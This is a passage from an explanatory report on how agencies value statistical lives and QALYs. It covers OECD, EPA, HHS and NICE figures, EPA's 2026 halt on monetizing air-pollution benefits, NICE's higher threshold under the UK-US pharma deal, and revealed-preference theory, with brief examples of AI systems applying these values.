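The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes values that its members may adopt. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* combines surveys with studies of behaviour from 2009 to 2023, gives more weight to precise estimates, and removes extreme ones. It then scales the averages to each country's income.

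The values are easiest to compare in 2022 dollars because the OECD, EPA and the transport department all publish a figure for that year. For HHS, the table applies the transport department's increase between 2013 and 2022 to the original $9.0 million, because both departments adjust for prices and incomes in similar ways.

| Body | Evidence | How it reaches a central value | VSL in 2022 dollars |
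|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Transportation | Review for its 2013 guidance | Value for 2012, raised with prices and incomes | $12.5 million |
| HHS (Kearsley) | Review published in 2016 | Midpoint of a range, raised with prices and incomes | About $12.2 million |
| EPA | 26 studies from 1974–1991 | Mean of a fitted curve, raised with prices only | $10.7 million |
| OECD, for the United States | Studies from 2009–2023 | Weighted mean, scaled to national income | $8.5 million |
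| OECD, for all its members | Studies from 2009–2023 | Weighted mean, scaled to members' income | $7.1 million |

A rule that cost $11 million per death prevented would pass a cost-benefit test using the two departments' values but fail using the other three. Part of the gap between EPA and the departments probably comes from income growth, which EPA leaves out when it updates its central value. The OECD's lower figure for the United States is harder to trace to one cause, because it uses different studies and a different averaging method.

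The OECD's own values have also changed. Its 2012 report recommended a figure for member countries equivalent to $4.6 million in 2022 dollars, after adjusting for inflation and income growth. The new figure is about 50 percent higher. The OECD had gathered new studies, begun to include evidence from behaviour as well as surveys, and switched from a median to a mean. These changes would have raised the official value even if people in member countries cared about safety as much as before.

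### Whose lives count for how much

Older people have fewer years to lose, which is one objection to using the same VSL at every age. They wouldn't necessarily pay less to avoid a small risk, though, because they may have more savings and fewer other uses for them, and each remaining year may matter more when few are left.

The evidence on age is mixed. EPA describes eight wage studies that looked at age, and five of them found that older workers were paid significantly less for bearing risk. Survey results also differ. One survey found that the amount people would pay changed significantly after age 70. Another found that people aged 70 and over would pay 20 percent less, but the difference could have been due to chance.

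EPA has tried both ways of adjusting for age. Its studies of the Clean Air Act in the 1990s used a VSLY to calculate an alternative to the main results, and a 2002 study of air pollution applied different values to different ages. EPA now recommends neither, because a VSLY assumes that every year is worth the same, which some studies contradict, and there is too little evidence to set a separate value for each age. It also notes the ethical objection that lower values for some groups imply less protection for them. The choice matters for air pollution rules because fine particles disproportionately affect people who are already ill. For someone with ten years left, replacing HHS's VSL with its VSLY at a 3 percent discount rate would cut the value of preventing the death by more than 60 percent.

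Other proposals would instead raise the value for children, such as the doubled value that the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted and then withdrew. Children's longer remaining lives don't easily justify a doubling. At a 3 percent discount rate, a child's 70 remaining years count as about 29, which are worth $17.8 million at HHS's VSLY, only a quarter more than the VSL for a 40-year-old. Without discounting, the figure would be about $24 million. A doubled value therefore has to rest mainly on evidence that people care more about risks to children. Viscusi told the Commission in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to the Federal Register. The OECD also advises against a higher value for children until the evidence improves.

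EPA's science advisers support raising the VSL as Americans grow richer over time, but not varying it between rich and poor Americans alive today. An agency that follows this advice values protecting someone in 2040 more than protecting someone in 2026 because incomes will be higher, but ignores much larger income differences between people living in the same year.

Ignoring those differences can itself favour one group over another. Suppose VSLs rise in proportion to income, and $14.1 million is right for someone with the median income. Someone with half that income then has a VSL of about $7 million. If a rule costs $10 million per death prevented and people with this lower income pay for it through higher prices, the rule is approved at the official value even though they would rather keep the money. If a company's wealthy owners pay instead, the same people gain safety without paying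 for it.

In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis, to let them take account of who gains and who pays. Agencies could multiply each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight, equal to

(median income ÷ the group's income)^1.4.

The reasoning was that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Someone with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.6, and someone with twice the median gets about 0.38. The rule that costs $10 million per death prevented still fails if safety is valued at the poorer group's own $7 million and that group pays, because the same weight multiplies both the benefit and the cost. If people with twice the median income pay instead, the weighted benefit is about $18.6 million and the weighted cost about $3.8 million, so the rule passes.

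Weights like these make explicit a judgement that is implicit in a uniform VSL, and they apply it to costs as well as to safety. But the result depends heavily on the exponent, which no study can settle, and critics argued that taxes and benefits redistribute income better than safety rules do. The weights were optional, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to rescind the revision and restore the 2003 version of the circular, the version Kearsley cites for HHS's 2026 values.

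The OECD does recommend different values for different countries, in proportion to income per head. The average in its global sample of studies is $5.5 million, but adjusting it to the income of the world's population lowers it to $2.7 million. The OECD says a single value may be more appropriate where countries make policy together, as in the European Union, or where a policy on air pollution or climate change affects many countries.

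### EPA stops putting a value on cleaner air

EPA's VSL has long mattered most for deaths from fine particles and ozone. According to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026), preventing these deaths has provided most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation over several decades.

An air-pollution analysis usually has four steps. EPA estimates how many tons of pollution a rule will prevent, then how that changes the air people breathe, then how many fewer of them will die or fall ill. Finally, it multiplies the deaths prevented by the VSL and adds a value for the illnesses. In January 2026, the agency stopped after the first step in its economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines. EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone. It would still count emissions,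 but would not resume monetizing the benefits until it had enough confidence in its models.

EPA's stated reason was uncertainty. It argued that single dollar figures had given the public a false sense of precision, and that the effects of pollution become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner. It questioned whether to count gains in places that already meet the national air standards. It also criticised its own shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, because a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than a ton released far from anyone.

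The objection to national averages is somewhat persuasive for this rule, because EPA expected the rule to raise costs for only about three new turbines a year, at sites not yet known. It was also unclear whether emissions would rise or fall. Nitrogen oxides help form both pollutants, and EPA's annual figures to 2032 add up to anything between a cut of about 765 tons and an increase of 220 tons.

EPA nevertheless put a dollar value on the costs. It estimated that the rule would save industry between $33.8 million and $87.0 million at a 3 percent discount rate, assuming that companies would build two to four turbines of a certain type every five years. Hubbell and Krupnick object that the agency left out the benefits because they were uncertain, but discussed the uncertainty in costs in only a few lines, without quantifying it. Because the savings are in dollars and the health effects are given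 only in tons of pollution, a reader can't subtract one from the other.

Hubbell and Krupnick also dispute that the benefits are too uncertain to use. The National Academies and EPA's own advisory panels have repeatedly reviewed and supported the methods. EPA's software, whose development Hubbell led while at the agency, produces ranges as well as central estimates. The air standards don't mark a level below which pollution is harmless, and most of the evidence suggests that risk keeps falling as the air gets cleaner. Hubbell and Krupnick accept that estimates become less certain at low concentrations. But some recent studies find that each unit of pollution does more harm at those concentrations, so the estimates could be too low as well as too high.

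An analyst can sometimes reach a decision with an uncertain estimate. A rule that costs $100 million breaks even if it prevents about seven deaths at HHS's central VSL, or about 15 at the low value. If an analyst can say only that the rule will prevent between 20 and 60 deaths, its benefits still exceed its costs. Tons of emissions alone don't allow this comparison because, as Robinson points out, an analyst can infer almost nothing about health from emissions without linking them to what people breathe.

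EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from two pollutants, but it did not publish a value of zero for human life. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's account of the dispute, quotes a New York Times headline that wrongly announced the agency had put a value on human life of "Zero Dollars". On its web page on the subject, updated on January 26, two weeks after it released the turbine rule, EPA still recommends its long-standing value of $7.4 million, in 2006 dollars, for every analysis that quantifies deaths prevented. A spokesperson told reporters, in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that the change "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" the effects on health.

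An AI system drafting an air rule could look up EPA's VSL and find it unchanged, but under the new practice it would have no estimate of deaths to multiply it by. The dollar totals would be the same as if the rule had no health benefits. EPA estimated up to $670 million in health benefits for its 2024 turbine proposal, which was stricter than the final rule, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. EPA gave no estimate for the final rule.

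The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email instructing staff to put the same language in the analysis for every new clean-air rule, not only for turbines. In May, EPA head Lee Zeldin told Congress that the agency was developing a more precise way to value health benefits and wanted its science advisers to support it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026).

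Leaving out the health gains doesn't always change the result of a benefit-cost test. EPA later repealed stricter limits on toxic emissions from coal plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the agency estimated in 2024 that the limits would cost companies $860 million and bring $430 million in health and climate benefits. On those figures, the repeal passes the test even with the health effects included.

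The repeal of most of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants is a much larger case. When EPA (2026) announced the repeal in September, it estimated savings of up to $310 billion. Power plants that burn more coal and gas also release more fine particles and more of the gases that form ozone. In November, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an analysis that Hubbell co-wrote for the research institute Resources for the Future, estimated that the lost health benefits were worth more than double the savings EPA had claimed. That estimate depends on the institute's models of electricity demand and air quality as well as on its VSL. If those models are right, the health losses would still be larger than the savings if the VSL were halved.

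## How health systems set a price for a year of healthy life

A VSL does little to help a committee choose between a migraine drug and a hip operation, because neither prevents many deaths. Health systems mostly measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead. Pricing a QALY requires two exchange rates. The first, between length and quality of life, comes from surveys and involves no money. The second is the cost-per-QALY threshold, which ministers now decide in England.

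### From a questionnaire to a weight

NICE, which assesses medicines for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, describes patients' health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three answers to each question, and the newer one, the EQ-5D-5L, has five. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*, the economist Chris Sampson explains that people given only three options often report no problems when they have minor ones. On the newer version, someone with moderate trouble walking, slight pain and no other problems is in state 31121, where each digit is the answer to one question.

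Researchers then ask members of the public how bad such states would be. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes ten years in a state, followed by death, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the weight is

7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

Some respondents would rather die at once than live in the state. The interviewer can then put ten years of full health before the ten years in the state, and again ask how many years of full health alone would be as good. If the answer is eight, adding the ten years in the state is as bad as losing two years of full health, so the weight is (8 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.2. In another method, the standard gamble, the interviewer asks for the highest risk of immediate death a person would accept for a cure. Someone who answers 30 percent also gives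 the state a weight of 0.7.

Five questions with five possible answers each produce 3,125 health states, too many to ask about, so researchers value a selection and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. NICE's old weights came from surveys in the 1990s. For the new ones, researchers set out to interview 1,200 members of the public, according to NICE (2025). *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports that the sample was representative and that the researchers dropped answers that respondents said they would reconsider. Relative to other problems, the new weights count anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities more heavily than the old ones did.

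Like other stated preferences, these answers don't require respondents to give anything up. They also mix dislike of illness with impatience. Someone who cares little about the distant future will readily give up the last few years of life, which lowers the weight even if the illness doesn't trouble them much. The calculation also assumes that a weight of 0.7 applies whether the illness lasts a month or a decade, but pain that is bearable for a month may not be bearable for ten years.

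### The cost per QALY of one treatment

Suppose that people with a lung disease live for five years on existing treatment, at a weight of 0.6, which comes to 3 QALYs. With a new drug they live for six years at a weight of 0.7, or 4.2 QALYs. The gain is 1.2 QALYs, of which 0.5 comes from better health in the first five years and 0.7 from the extra year. If the drug adds £40,000 to the cost of treating each patient, then, leaving out discounting, it costs

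£40,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ £33,300 per QALY.

Until April 2026, NICE's standard threshold was a range from £20,000 to £30,000. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine was considered good value below £20,000 but not above £30,000, and in between the committee also considered factors such as uncertainty in the evidence and how innovative the drug was. The lung drug would normally have failed under that range, but the committee could approve it under the new range of £25,000 to £35,000.

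The headline range also understates what the NHS will pay for some diseases. NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when patients stand to lose a lot of health under existing care. The smaller multiplier would reduce the lung drug's cost to about £27,800 per QALY, and the larger one to about £19,600. For the most severe diseases, a limit of £35,000 lets the NHS pay up to £59,500 for each unweighted QALY.

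### Two things a threshold can mean

A threshold can represent what people would pay for one more QALY, as does the £70,000 figure that the UK Treasury and England's health department use to appraise policies. A threshold can also represent opportunity cost, which is the health other patients lose when money from a fixed budget goes to something new.

Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York have estimated the opportunity cost for England by linking differences in NHS spending to death rates across disease areas. They have to account for sicker places getting more money, which can make extra spending look harmful. They then convert the effect on deaths and illness into QALYs. The Pharmaceutical Journal gives the York estimates as £5,000 to £15,000 per QALY, and the health department uses £15,000 in its impact assessments.

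The two figures can support opposite decisions about the lung drug. At £70,000 per QALY, its 1.2 QALYs are worth £84,000, more than twice the drug's £40,000 cost. But if that money comes out of existing care that produces a QALY for every £15,000, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs. Both calculations can be right. Together they suggest that the drug would be worth buying if the NHS had extra money, but not if it had to cut existing care.

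The figures differ because the NHS has a limited budget. If Parliament kept raising it and the NHS spent the money well, the cheapest ways of improving health would run out, and the opportunity cost of each further QALY would rise until it matched what people are willing to pay. The gap of more than fourfold is therefore some evidence that people would gain from a larger health budget, though taxes also have costs and the £70,000 figure comes from surveys.

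An AI that borrows a threshold needs to know what kind of threshold it is and who will pay. If the AI is helping a hospital divide a fixed budget, it should consider what the money would otherwise achieve. If it is assessing a safety rule that companies and their customers will pay for, people's willingness to pay is the better guide. If a patient asks whether to spend her own savings on a treatment that costs £40,000 per QALY, the fact that NICE would reject it is almost no evidence of whether it is worth the money to her.

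### A threshold set in a trade deal

NICE's old range lay between the two kinds of estimate. It had been in place for more than twenty years when a trade negotiation changed it. In December 2025 the United States agreed to charge no tariffs on British medicines for at least three years, and Britain agreed to pay more for new medicines. In a letter to MPs, the UK science department said the deal required NICE to adopt the higher threshold and the new set of health-state weights (DSIT, 2026). Britain also cut the rebate that companies pay the NHS on newer branded medicines from 22.5 percent in 2025 to 14.5 percent in 2026.

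NICE could not raise the threshold without a direction from ministers, who had no power to give one. The government proposed to give the health secretary that power and to free NICE from having to consult on the resulting changes to its methods. *Changes to NICE regulations* (DHSC, 2026), the health department's account of its consultation, records 203 responses. Of these, 76 percent opposed dropping the duty to consult, and 57 percent disagreed with limiting the power to the threshold. Many of those who disagreed with the limit wanted ministers to have no such power, while some businesses wanted it to go further. The government went ahead, and the power took effect on 24 March 2026, according to Lexis+ (2026).

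The health department argued that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. NICE still judges the evidence on each medicine. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, OHE, a health economics research organisation, agrees that elected politicians should arguably set the figure, but asks whether the new one was based on any evidence. The official impact assessment of the power to direct NICE doesn't answer that question, because the department left the costs and benefits blank, reasoning that only a later direction would have any effect.

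Ministers chose the new range partly to protect exports and attract investment. It doesn't estimate what people would pay for health or what the NHS gives up. An AI working on a NICE appraisal should still use the range, because it is the rule for that decision, but it would be a poor source for an AI trying to find out how much British people value their health.

The higher range also applies only to medicines and other products that go through NICE's technology appraisals. When the change took effect, NICE was still waiting to hear whether its clinical guidelines would follow. It will not routinely reopen past refusals, and the separate range for ultra-rare diseases, which starts at £100,000, stays the same. NICE told companies that committees must still consider the care that a new medicine displaces, "albeit at a higher value", but raising the threshold doesn't reduce how much health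 that care produces.

NICE (2025) already recommended 91 percent of the medicines it assessed, about 70 a year, and expected the change to add three to five. By July 2026 the health secretary reported nine extra approvals (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from DHSC SoS on UK-US Phama Deal 14.07.26*, 2026). That pace may not last, because NICE had paused some appraisals to wait for the new range. In September NICE approved the breast cancer drug Enhertu for a further group of patients after a two-year delay (pharmaphorum, *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*, 2026). The drug industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, 2026).

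### The new weights favour longer life

NICE confirmed the second change on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the same trade body. The change may affect some patients more than the threshold does. Researchers recalculated 39 past decisions with the new weights, and NICE published the results. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12 percent for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59 percent for non-cancer medicines that do not extend life, such as those for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis.

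The new weights are higher for most states of ill health, which has two effects. Suppose the weight for severe migraine rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the weight for successfully treated migraine rises from 0.7 to 0.82. An extra year of life with severe migraine now counts as 0.7 QALYs instead of 0.5. But successful treatment now adds only 0.12 QALYs a year instead of 0.2, so a drug that cost £20,000 per QALY now costs about £33,300 per QALY, even though its price and effectiveness haven't changed.

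The 59 percent figure comes from only 11 estimates. NICE points out that most of these medicines had very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could offset the change, and it doesn't expect many patients to lose access. The trade body ran its own analysis of 71 appraisals and thinks some patients could lose access.

### Which patients lose

It is easy to identify people who gain from the higher threshold, such as the women who can now have Enhertu, but harder to identify those who lose, because no one will know that a drug price caused a cancelled clinic or a longer wait. Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the losers would be "every other NHS patient".

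The UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals requires UK spending on new medicines to rise from 0.3 percent of national income to at least 0.6 percent in 2036. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (BMJ, July 2026), Cross, Claxton and Hill estimate that this will cost the NHS in England an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. Using the York research on how spending affects mortality, they calculate that taking this money from other care would cause about 229,000 deaths, mostly from cancer and heart, lung and digestive diseases. Earlier research suggests that the harm would be greater in poorer areas. The paper also lists cheaper ways to improve health, such as help to stop smoking, which costs at most £6,875 per QALY and often saves money.

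The government disputes the calculation. A spokesperson told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the deal would not take "essential funding from our frontline NHS services". Ministers put the cost at about £1 billion over the current spending period, to 2028/29. Francis Ruiz of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to announcement on UK-US pharmaceuticals deal*, said the outcome depends on where the money comes from. The health department confirmed to The Pharmaceutical Journal that until 2028/29 it will come from a budget increase the department had already received. Existing services may therefore avoid cuts, but they will not get money that could have gone to them.

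A published reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that Cross and colleagues count the cost of the medicines but give no value to the health they produce. It adds that the NHS might cut its least useful services instead of average ones, and that medicine prices often fall by more than 90 percent when patents expire. Applying the same method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors in training, the reply gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths by 2036. It uses the BMJ paper's figure of £153,000 per death, then adds 12 percent for social care. The paper's headline figures imply about £195,000 per death, which would reduce the pay result to between 77,000 and 92,000. Even that range is startling for a pay settlement, and it shows that almost any large commitment from a fixed budget appears to cause many deaths if the analyst leaves out the benefits.

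If all £44.7 billion bought health at the new upper limit of £35,000 per QALY, patients would gain about 1.3 million QALYs. The same money would have produced about 3 million in existing care, at £15,000 per QALY. So even counting these benefits, the deal would reduce the nation's health unless existing care costs more than twice the department's figure per QALY, or the later fall in prices more than doubles what the NHS gets for its money. The loss is larger if, as Cross and colleagues argue, much of the money only raises the price of medicines that the NHS would have bought anyway. The claim that the deal would reduce health is therefore better supported than the estimated death toll. QALYs can't be used to judge whether tariff-free exports and new investment make up for the loss.

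The government has refused to publish its impact assessment, saying this could harm international relations and commercial interests. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, to investigate, and it has agreed to examine the long-term cost, according to Healthcare Management's *Minister confirms £1bn cost of US pharma deal will be met*.

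### American values are much higher

The United States has no national cost-per-QALY threshold. The best-known figures come from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private non-profit that assesses new drugs. It calculates the prices at which a drug would cost $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY and treats that price range as fair. Insurers can use these prices in negotiations, but nobody has to follow them.

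The US health department, HHS, uses a far higher value in its analyses of regulations. Kearsley derives it in the same way as the value of a life year, but divides the department's VSL by the QALYs, not the years, that an average 40-year-old has left. After weighting for average health at each age, 33.6 QALYs remain, or 19.5 after discounting at 3 percent:

$14.1 million ÷ 19.5 ≈ $723,000.

The department values a QALY at $726,000, more than its $611,000 for an ordinary life year, because the average person isn't in full health and an ordinary year amounts to only about 0.84 of a QALY. Dividing $611,000 by 0.84 gives about $727,000, which differs from the published figure because of rounding. The low and high estimates for a QALY are $339,000 and $1,105,000, and a 7 percent discount rate raises the central estimate to $1,205,000.

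| Figure | Amount per QALY | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| York estimates | £5,000–£15,000 | Health lost elsewhere in the NHS |
| NICE's standard threshold | £25,000–£35,000 | Spending rule directed by ministers |
| UK Treasury and health department | £70,000 (2020/21 prices) | What people would pay, from surveys |
| ICER | $100,000–$150,000 | A private body's benchmark for drug prices |
| HHS (Kearsley) | $726,000 | What people would pay, derived from the VSL |

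The British £70,000 and the American $726,000 are both meant to reflect what people would pay, but the American figure is much higher at any recent exchange rate. Americans have higher incomes. HHS also derives its figure from its VSL, so anything that makes the VSL high raises the figure too. This method assumes that people value relief from illness at the same rate per QALY as a lower risk of death, which may not be true.

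No health system could use $726,000 per QALY as a general spending limit. Giving each of about 340 million Americans an extra tenth of a QALY at that price would cost nearly $25 trillion, most of the country's annual output. People may well pay at that rate for a small reduction in risk, but they could not pay it for every improvement medicine can offer.

### The disability objection and American law

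Suppose a drug gives two people ten more years of life each. The first is in full health and gains 10 QALYs, while the second has a disability that gives each year a weight of 0.6 and so gains 6. If the drug costs £180,000 per person, it costs £18,000 per QALY for the first person and £30,000 for the second. Disability advocates object that this treats a disabled person's survival as worth less. The philosopher John Harris called it double jeopardy, because people already disadvantaged by a disability then get lower priority for life-saving treatment. The weights also come mostly from people without the disability, who tend to think it is worse than people who have it say it is.

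Bodies such as NICE judge treatments for groups of patients and don't rank individuals, but this doesn't help people whose disease is itself disabling. A drug that adds five years to the lives of people with muscular dystrophy will still produce fewer QALYs than one that does the same for people who are otherwise well.

A better reply is that the low weight also helps disabled people, because it makes treatments for their condition score well. If life with the disability had a weight of 1, curing it would produce no QALYs. If the weights came from disabled people's own, higher ratings, a cure would produce fewer QALYs than it does now. NICE's new weights have already had this effect, by raising the value of longer life in poor health and lowering the value of relief.

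Analysts can avoid this conflict by valuing added years separately from improvements in health. ICER reports a second measure, the equal value of life years gained, which weights every added year at about 0.85, the average person's health, no matter who receives it. Improvements in years that patients would have lived anyway still count as they do in a QALY. The lung drug would produce 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.35 units instead of 1.2, at about £29,600 each. But a drug that adds five years in severe pain scores the same as one that adds five comfortable years. HHS similarly values all added years alike and uses QALYs for changes in health.

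American law has moved in the same direction. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's first plan to ration care in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, partly because the plan's quality-of-life ratings appeared to discriminate against disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover or pay. The act puts a similar limit on the research institute it created to compare treatments. When Medicare negotiates drug prices under a 2022 law, it may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services bars organisations the department funds, including state Medicaid programmes, from denying or limiting care using measures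 that discount added years of life because of disability. The House of Representatives passed a wider ban on QALYs in federal health programmes that year, but it did not become law.

None of these provisions stops a department from using QALYs to analyse a regulation, and HHS published its $726,000 value in March 2026. An AI system drafting a food-safety analysis for HHS would follow departmental guidance if it used that value. If the same system helped a state Medicaid programme refuse a drug for costing too much per QALY, it could put the state in breach of the 2024 rule.

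## When a person's choices show what they value

An agency that takes its VSL from wages and an AI assistant that studies its user's past purchases both let people's behaviour guide decisions about their safety. One common argument for this, based on welfare, is that people usually know more about what is good for them than an official or an AI does, so their choices are evidence of it. The other, based on autonomy, is that people are entitled to decide which risks to take with their own lives, even if they decide badly.

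These reasons can lead to different conclusions about what an assistant should do. Suppose the car buyer tells her assistant to leave off the $600 safety package. If autonomy is what matters, the assistant should do as she asks even if it is sure she is making a mistake, though it can explain its concern. If only welfare matters, her instruction is strong evidence of what is good for her, but better evidence could outweigh it. Now suppose she hasn't mentioned the package, and the assistant knows only that she refused similar equipment on her last car. She has made no decision about this car for the assistant to respect. Her earlier refusal matters only as evidence, and the assistant has to judge how strong it is.

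Most uses of observed choices in policy resemble the second case. The infantrymen who reenlisted accepted the Army's bonus and the dangers of the job, but nobody asked them whether truck drivers should get the better body armour. An analyst who uses the infantrymen's low VSL to answer that question can't appeal to their consent and has to argue that reenlistment shows what armour is worth to them.

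Broughel quotes a well-known defence of this approach by the British economist Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, who held that public decisions should reflect the "interests, preferences and attitudes to risk" of the people affected. But preferences can conflict with interests. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that getting what one prefers is not the same as being well off, though preferences can still be evidence of what makes people better off. Sarch (2015) replies that treating preferences as evidence is an incomplete defence until someone shows that the evidence is reliable enough, or at least the best available. The reliability of this evidence varies with the choice being made.

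### Beliefs, duties and habits

The philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates the role of belief with Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he could have left with her, but his choice doesn't show that he would rather die than do so. In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues give a financial example. Some American workers put all their retirement savings into their employer's shares. Many of them may be trying to avoid risk, even though the choice is risky, because workers in surveys rate those shares as less risky, on average, than a diversified fund.

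People also choose things for reasons other than their own good. In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even though they know it will leave them worse off. A nurse who stays on an infectious ward for no extra pay may value her life as much as anyone does, but a researcher who looked only at her pay and risk would infer a VSL of zero.

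Even people who know the facts and are trying to pursue their own interests don't always make choices that serve those interests. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's real interests. They list five situations in which the two are likely to differ: when people accept a default, when the options are complicated, when they have little experience of the results, when someone is marketing to them, and when benefits and drawbacks arrive at different times.

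Defaults can have a large effect on what people choose. At four American companies where new employees had to sign up for a retirement savings plan, 25 to 43 percent had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 percent were members after six months. An analyst who used membership to judge how much people value their old age would reach opposite conclusions about similar employees.

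Delay creates another problem. Suppose that going for a medical test has a cost of 4 today, in units of well-being, and brings a benefit of 6 later. A person with what economists call present bias counts everything in the future at half its value. A month beforehand, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the test is worth

−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1,

and the person plans to go. On the day, the cost is immediate and only the benefit is halved:

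−4 + ½ × 6 = −1.

If a person makes a plan but stays at home instead of carrying it out, both the plan and the failure to follow it are behaviour, and they imply opposite preferences. Beshears and colleagues conclude that an analyst then needs a further ethical assumption to decide which preference counts.

Safety decisions often involve several of these problems at once. The expense or inconvenience of a seat belt or smoke alarm is immediate, the benefit is uncertain and may be years away, and most people never get useful feedback. Someone who drives without a seat belt for ten years and never crashes has learned almost nothing about the risk, but may feel more confident than before.

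In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious way to use inconsistent choices. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose the car buyer always takes protection against a 1-in-10,000 risk of death when it costs $300 and never when it costs $900. At $600, she takes it if the order form already includes it, but not if she has to add it herself. Her choices show that her VSL is between $3 million and $9 million, but not whether the protection is worth $600 to her.

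This approach never overrules a consistent choice, which is a weakness when the choice rests on a mistake. If she keeps refusing the package because she consistently underestimates the risk, the rule treats her refusal as a sign that refusing is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, such as setting aside choices that people made under a clear misunderstanding, but someone then has to decide what counts as a clear misunderstanding.

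### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many economists respond to these problems by trying to work out what people would choose if they had full information, full attention and perfect self-control. Hausman calls this purifying preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent, whose clear preferences would emerge if psychological influences didn't distort the person's choices. They see no reason to believe such an agent exists.

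In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational because both groups could leave with the same things. But that doesn't show that either value is the mistaken one, and removing every error of reasoning may not produce a single correct price.

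Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front. They then suppose that Joe has unlimited knowledge, attention and self-control. He now knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that neither is better overall. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. The cafeteria's owner then can't justify putting the fruit there by saying that Joe really wants it.

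Hausman thinks purification can still sometimes work without any inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one, other people can reasonably say that she would rather not binge. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when a household overpays for electricity because the tariffs are confusing.

The objection therefore limits purification but doesn't rule it out. Someone who misjudges a risk, like someone who misreads an electricity tariff, is wrong about a fact. If the car buyer underestimates how much the package cuts her risk, an analyst can correct the number without changing her values. But if her answer changes with the layout of the order form, she may have no underlying VSL. Whoever designs the form will influence what she buys, so an AI that designs it can't justify the result by pointing to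 her purchase.

### Low willingness to pay can mean poverty

A low VSL can reflect a lack of money rather than a lack of concern, as it may have for the Kenyan households in the spring study.

At the other extreme, Broughel describes a dying billionaire with no heirs who would spend his whole fortune on a few more hours of life support. He would pay that much because money will soon be useless to him. His choice doesn't show that those hours matter more than the years of life the same money could buy for hundreds of other people.

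Poverty can also change what people want. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws on Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to what they lack. A worker who has never had a safe job may not ask for one. Giving such workers more money would show how much of their low VSL came from being short of cash, but their expectations might take much longer to change.

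The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, defends willingness to pay despite this. In *Valuing Life* (2014), he separates easy cases, in which the people a rule protects also pay for it, from harder ones, in which others pay some of the cost. In the easy cases, a rule that costs poor people more than they would be willing to pay makes their poverty worse.

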